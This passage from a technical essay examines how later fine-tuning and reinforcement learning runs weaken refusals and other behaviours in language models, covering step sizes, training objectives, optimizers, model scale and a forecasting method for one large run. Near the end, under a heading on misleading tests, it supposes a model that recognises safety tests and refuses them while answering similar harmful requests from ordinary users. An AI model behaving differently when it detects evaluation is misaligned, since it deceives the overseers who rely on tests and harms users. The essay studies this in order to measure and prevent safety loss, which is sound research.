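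The reinforcement learning updates were almost orthogonal, although *The Path Not Taken* reports that separate runs change similar weights. Both can be true because orthogonal updates can change the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Averaging two orthogonal updates keeps only half of each, so the merged model moves only halfway towards either solution, whereas averaging identical updates would keep their full effect.

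The test of gradient noise proposed earlier averages the final weights of several runs. If the runs learn the new task in different directions, averaging removes some of the new skill along with the noise, so the averaged model should be tested on the new task as well as on refusals.

### How large a step is safe?

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study how the size of a step affects learning from a reward of 0 or 1. Let m measure how well an update separates correct answers from wrong ones, and let C bound the error from treating the model as linear. An update of length η then raises the log-odds of a correct answer by at least

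ηm − Cη².

Suppose m is 0.1 and C is 10. An update of length 0.005 raises the log-odds by at least 0.00025. At a length of 0.02, the possible error is twice the expected gain, so success may fall. Convergence is guaranteed if the update length η is at most m/(2C), which is 0.005 here. This limit gets smaller as answers get longer. Suk and Duan also construct a case in which overly large steps drive the success rate to zero, although every update points in a useful direction.

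These results concern success on the new task, so a step below the threshold can still damage an old behaviour. They explain why reinforcement learning often needs small steps, which may also reduce forgetting.

### Six objectives compared

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning are not the only choices. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives, none of which had the model learn from its own fresh answers. They used LoRA with the same rank and learning rate throughout:

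- **Supervised fine-tuning** includes no explicit safety signal.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one.
- **Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a control marker, such as one for "safe", before each prompt.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request.
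- **KL-regularized fine-tuning** penalizes divergence from the starting model.

The table gives the harmful-response rate for Llama-3.1-8B in per cent, averaged over several amounts of training. The harmful requests came with prompts designed to bypass refusals.

| Objective | School mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
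| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Conditional | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| KL-regularized | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the training objective becomes one of the main influences on safety in longer runs, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO doing worst. The averages give this limited support. Outside mathematics, the objectives differ by at most 1.6 points, and each average has a 95% confidence interval of almost ±2 points. In mathematics, KL regularization has the highest rate and supervised fine-tuning the second lowest. The objectives began to diverge at about 200,000 tokens, so averaging may hide differences that appear only after more training.

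ORPO had the lowest harmful-response rate in mathematics, but its training data included unsafe answers as rejected examples. DPO's data did too, so these examples can't fully explain ORPO's result, but they mean that neither method tests the objective alone. ORPO also learned less than inoculation prompting, reaching 60.0% accuracy after 800,000 tokens compared with 73.5%. Their harmful-response rates at that point were 8.7% and 9.3%, respectively.

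The objectives also differed in their effect on character, which the researchers measured with questions designed to detect Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers that matched these traits. ORPO and KL regularization produced no statistically significant change. Inoculation prompting therefore did little to protect character, even where it helped with refusals.

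The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, may have been too weak to protect refusals. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a separate study of LoRA, found that a coefficient of 0.001 still allowed significant forgetting, while 0.01 almost eliminated it but also reduced learning. Combining the weaker penalty with replay of older kinds of data cut forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing learning.

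### When the reward opposes the old behaviour

A reward for correct mathematics does not favour answering dangerous requests over refusing them. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics or coding. On five sets of harmful prompts, the models generally stayed as safe as before or became safer. Some of the starting models were base or mathematics models, which probably had less safety training to lose than a finished chat model.

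Their theory gives the condition for this result. For a given prompt, let s be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if not, and let w = exp(reward/β). At the optimum with a KL penalty, the probability of a safe answer changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same rewards, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The formula treats each prompt separately, however. It leaves out the possibility that training on one prompt changes the answers to another, which is how harmless data weaken refusals in the first place.

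Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of complying by 148, and refusals fall to 11%. With β = 1, the model still refuses 87% of the time. Without a penalty, the nearest solution that always earns the reward never refuses, so a bias towards small changes can't protect a behaviour that the model must give up to earn the reward.

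The closest published case may be an experiment by Chen, Razin and colleagues that rewarded answers for following the user's instructions, so a refusal would usually have received no reward. Of the tasks they used for reinforcement learning, only this one made Llama-3.1-8B much worse on other tests, by 3.4 points with GRPO and 7.7 with REINFORCE. It was also the task on which the KL penalty made a difference for Llama models. These losses are averages over safety and other tests, so they don't show that refusals declined. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2 points with GRPO.

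A developer can check for this conflict before training by having the starting model answer a sample of the run's prompts, including any it ought to refuse, and scoring every answer with the reward function. If answers that keep the old behaviour score lower on average than answers that drop it, the run will reward the model for abandoning the behaviour, and lowering the learning rate will mainly delay its disappearance.

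## Whether the predictions carry over to frontier models

Researchers have tested most of these predictions on small models. The table lists the main ones with the largest model in each test.

| Prediction | Tested by | Largest model (weights) | Optimizer | Later run | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and curvature give the damage | Watts and colleagues | 60 million | Not varied | Supervised | Pretraining loss |
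| Flatter checkpoints forget less | Watts and colleagues | 1 billion | AdamW or SAM before the run | Supervised | Capabilities |
| High learning rates forget more at matched loss | Rofin and colleagues | 1 billion | AdamW | Supervised | Capabilities |
| Overlap with sensitive directions tracks harm | Springer, Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | Not varied | Supervised | Refusals |
| Curvature along the update picks the data mix | Kalra and colleagues | 7 billion | AdamW | Mid-training | Capabilities |
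| Lower rates and larger batches keep refusals | Kim and colleagues | 7 billion | AdamW | Supervised | Refusals |
| Matching the pretraining optimizer helps | Liu and colleagues, Qu and colleagues | 7 billion | AdamW, Muon | Supervised | Capabilities |
| Flatter solutions keep more general ability | O'Neill and colleagues | 8 billion | AdamW, Muon | Supervised | Instruction following |
| Reinforcement learning forgets less | Chen, Razin and colleagues | 8 billion | Not varied | Reinforcement learning | Mostly capabilities |

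In this table, the tests that measured only refusals used models with at most seven billion weights. Kimi describes its K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion weights, which is 400 times as many.

Comparing total weights overstates the gap for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned three such models, and each reached about the loss expected of an ordinary model sized at the geometric mean of the active and total weights. The model in *Kimi K2* (2025) has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active, so by this rule it would behave like an ordinary model with about 180 billion. The rule describes loss on new tasks and may not hold for forgetting.

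O'Neill and colleagues found that their LoRA settings for smaller models also worked without retuning on models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. But they measured forgetting only in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### What developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally do not publish the optimizer, learning rate, batch size or number of updates they use to post-train their leading models, so outsiders can't apply the damage formulas to those models. Developers of open models publish more, though rarely the full training recipe.

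*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives settings for a model with 550 billion weights, and *K2-Horizon* gives them for one with 375 billion. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) give figures for reinforcement learning and distillation.

| Report | Stage | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
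| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Supervised, first part | Peak rate 0.000015; up to 19 million tokens per update; 3,200 updates |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Supervised, second part | Peak rate 0.00001; up to 33 million tokens per update; 300 updates |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Reinforcement learning | Batch of 8,192; 16 answers per prompt |
| *K2-Horizon* | Supervised, after reinforcement learning | 280 billion tokens at a constant rate, then 50 billion while the rate falls to a tenth |
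| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Supervised | Muon; peak rate 0.00003; 8.4 million tokens per update; 47 or 167 billion tokens |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Supervised | AdamW; rate falls from 0.00005 to 0.000005; batch of 128 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Reinforcement learning, first stage | AdamW; rate 0.000003; 128 prompts with 16 answers each; about 180 updates |
| *GLM-5* | Final distillation | Batch of 1,024; one answer per prompt |

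These runs use far more data per update than the controlled tests. Kim and colleagues' standard batch was 16 short examples. In *K2-Horizon*, the last 50 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning for the 7-billion-weight model took 500 updates, or 100 million tokens per update.

Most of the supervised recipes reduce the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs with and without such a decay. The two runs ended at nearly the same validation loss, but accuracy on the instruction-following test fell from 78% before fine-tuning to 39% with the decay and 15% without it. If this single comparison holds more widely, a decay protects old behaviours during the run, even if it leaves a sharper model for the next run.

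The optimizers also differ from those in the tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pretraining a model of 1.6 trillion weights mostly with Muon, and the Mellum2 developers kept Muon for fine-tuning, which follows the advice to match optimizers. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a version of Muon that splits the query and key weights by attention head before equalizing each update, and notes that the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 teams also found this better. Splitting the weights changes the direction of the update, so results for ordinary Muon may not apply.

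Muon pretraining became a disadvantage for later fine-tuning at about 10 tokens per weight in Li and colleagues' models, which had 600 million weights. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model saw 33 trillion tokens, or about 118 per weight if treated as an ordinary model of 280 billion weights. The trend would put it well past that point, but this extrapolates across a more than 400-fold difference in size.

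### Larger batches and longer runs

When noise makes up most of the gradient, the formula for random drift under Adam does not depend on batch size. If the first supervised stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* used Adam, the formula gives a drift of about 0.0005 per weight, allowing for the falling learning rate. Kim and colleagues' standard run on Dolly had a drift of about 0.0006.

At 19 million tokens per update, however, noise may no longer make up most of the gradient. Adam's steps would then point more consistently along the average gradient. Random drift would shrink, but the damage from steady movement would grow with the square of the number of updates. What the model forgets would depend more on the training data than on the batch size.

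Weights that the new task hardly uses may also drift less than the formula suggests. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to its divisor, so weights with extremely small gradients barely move. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* found that stable fine-tuning of its mixture-of-experts model depended critically on this constant.

Larger batches do not reduce the number of updates in proportion either. *Two Clocks* (2026) studies this in reinforcement learning using the critical batch, the size at which a run needs twice as many samples as it would with a very small batch. A run with a batch eight times that size needs 4.5 times as many samples as a run at the critical batch, so it still takes more than half as many updates. The critical batch also falls as the learning rate grows.

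Longer reinforcement learning can move weights further. In the first stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 180 updates at a learning rate of 0.000003 can move a weight by at most about 0.0005. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. At the learning rate in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 5,000 updates could move a weight by up to 0.015. The published objective in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and the one for reasoning in *GLM-5* also omit the KL penalty. However, a large model may need fewer updates. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion weights, which learned much faster than smaller models.

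A long training run can also undo some of its own gains. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* collected the successful answers from a GRPO run and fine-tuned two copies of the starting model on them. One copy was trained on the answers in their original order and the other in a random order. For a Llama model with three billion weights trained on coding, the final success rate averaged 12.4 points below each problem's earlier best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the random order. The data and settings were the same, so the order caused the difference. If refusal training is concentrated early in a long run, refusals could fade in the same way, although these experiments covered only reasoning and coding.

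### Wider models

Suppose an output is the sum of n weights, and a new task requires it to rise by 1. Each weight has to move by only 1/n, so the weight vector moves a distance of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.01 for 10,000. With more weights, the features in earlier layers can stay closer to where they started, which is called the lazy regime. Kalra and colleagues cite work in which staying in this regime reduces forgetting.

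A shorter distance does not guarantee less damage. If an old behaviour depends on the same output, its curvature along the movement is n, so the damage is ½ × n × 1/n, or ½ at every width. Developers also might not lower the learning rate for wider models. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the best rate hardly changed with model size, although the larger models became unstable first at the highest rate tested.

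The evidence on model size is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models tolerated more random noise. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments on models with one to seven billion weights, in which the larger models forgot more during repeated instruction tuning. They may have forgotten more because they had more ability to lose. Neither result shows how size affects the loss of refusals during a later training run.

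### When the later run defends the old behaviour

The theory of Springer, Lee and colleagues assumes that nothing in the later run trains the model to keep the old behaviour. Large developers often include such training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA kept 45,000 safety examples from an earlier model, added about 90,000 translated ones, and included safety among the reinforcement learning tasks. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes putting safety rewards in the same training loop as capability rewards.

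In the earlier example of curvature coupling, the refusal weight s drifted by 0.05t² and the damage grew as t⁴. We can counter this by adding the refusal loss to the training objective with a weight of 0.1, so that its gradient pulls s back in proportion to its drift. The damage at t = 2 is then about 0.06 instead of 0.2, and over longer times it grows as t². Refusals still weaken because the push from the new task keeps growing.

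Rewards reinforce a behaviour only weakly while it is intact. If a model refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time, all 16 sampled answers will be refusals in 85% of cases. The answers then earn the same reward, so the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. If the model refuses 90% of the time, all 16 answers will be refusals in only 19% of cases. The reinforcement therefore becomes much stronger after refusals have started to fail. Rewards may also do little to preserve behaviours that the safety prompts do not test, such as an aspect of the model's character.

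### Did earlier behaviours survive?

Several developers found that later training stages damaged earlier skills, and added more training to restore them. The GLM-5 team ran supervised fine-tuning, then separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general quality. *GLM-5* warns that such a sequence can gradually degrade earlier abilities, so in a final stage the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints, which act as teachers. The model writes an answer, and the advantage of each word is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that word to the model's. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.3, the advantage is 1.1.

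*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher of this kind as a memory of a previous training stage. For refusals, such a teacher has an advantage over a simple reward because it can correct the model as soon as the model's probabilities differ from its own, even if every sampled answer is still a refusal. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also use distillation, each with more than ten specialised teachers, mainly to combine skills.

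*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that training a model to follow precise instructions could lower its scores on tests of human preference, but later preference training had little effect on instruction following. The developers therefore put the instruction stage first. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a single stage of supervised fine-tuning clearly worsened the model's performance on tasks with long inputs and short outputs, and a second stage restored it.

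These examples concern capabilities and style. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) provides some evidence on safety, from a model that learned five domains in sequence, ending with instruction following. Adding replay, guided by the previous version of the model, raised the final safety score by 9.36 points over sequential distillation alone, but raised the logic, mathematics and code scores by only about 3 points each. Safety may therefore have been more fragile than the other skills, although final scores do not show when the model lost it.

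No developer appears to have published refusal rates after every stage of post-training for a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The available reports are good evidence that forgetting still occurs in large models and that developers can repair some of it, but they do not show how much the choice of optimizer contributed.

### Lost behaviours and misleading tests

A lower test score does not always mean that a model has lost a behaviour. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, the scoring software for MuSR, a reasoning test, read only answers on a line with a particular format. The mathematics stage had changed how the model formatted its answers, so much of the apparent forgetting was a failure to write that line. The paper does count a drop on another test, GYM, as forgetting. That score fell from 43.2 to 30.6 during the code stage.

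A test can also hide a real loss if the model recognises some harmful requests as tests and refuses them, but answers similar requests from ordinary users. Suppose it recognises 60% of test requests and refuses all of those, and refuses 90% of other harmful requests, including those from ordinary users. Its measured refusal rate is 96%. If a later run lowers its refusal rate on the other requests to 70% but also teaches it to recognise 90% of the tests, the measured rate rises to 97%, even though the model now answers three times as many harmful requests from ordinary users.

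The damage formulas can't detect this, because they measure the old behaviour with the same test requests. Developers could compare the model's behaviour on ordinary safety tests with its behaviour on requests that closely resemble real use, and check whether the gap grows from one training stage to the next.

### A forecast for one large run

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion weights on coding, using 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning. The learning rate is constant, and the training data include some safety prompts. The model currently refuses 99% of harmful test requests. A forecast based on the refusal experiments above would have to extrapolate to a model roughly 70 times larger. A pilot run on the model itself avoids extrapolating across sizes, but the developer must still extrapolate from a short run to a long one.

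After 100 updates of the pilot, the KL divergence between the old and new answers to the test requests is 0.0002. The forecast for 3,000 updates depends on how this grows:

| Cause of the damage | Growth | Divergence after 200 updates | After 3,000 updates | Lowest possible refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Proportional to updates | 0.0004 | 0.006 | 97.5% |
| Steady movement | Square of updates | 0.0008 | 0.18 | 80% |
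| Curvature coupling | Fourth power of updates | 0.0032 | Beyond the formula's range | No useful limit |

The last column gives the lowest refusal rate possible at each divergence for a model that starts at 99%. This bound is tighter than Pinsker's inequality because it uses the starting rate.

Suppose the pilot gives a divergence of 0.0008 after 200 updates. This points to steady movement, so the forecast is a refusal rate of at least 80% on these requests. The inputs are not equally reliable:

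| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before the run | 99% | Measured |
| Divergence after 100 and 200 updates | 0.0002 and 0.0008 | Measured |
| Growth from 200 to 3,000 updates | Square of updates | Extrapolated |
| Strength of the safety rewards once refusals weaken | None assumed | Unknown |
| Refusals when the model does not recognise a test | None assumed | Unknown |
| Effect of later training stages | None assumed | Unknown |

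The extrapolation from the pilot could be wrong in either direction. The refusal loss gets steeper as the model becomes less certain, so the damage could grow faster than extrapolated. But the safety prompts also have more effect once the model complies in some of its answers, which could slow the damage.

The developer can check the divergence during the full run. It should be about 0.0072 after 600 updates if the square law still holds. A much higher value would be a reason to stop and try a lower learning rate or more safety data. Measuring such small divergences takes many sampled answers. Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible next word, instead of only the word the model chose, reduces the sampling error. *DeepSeek-V4* uses the same calculation to make distillation more stable.
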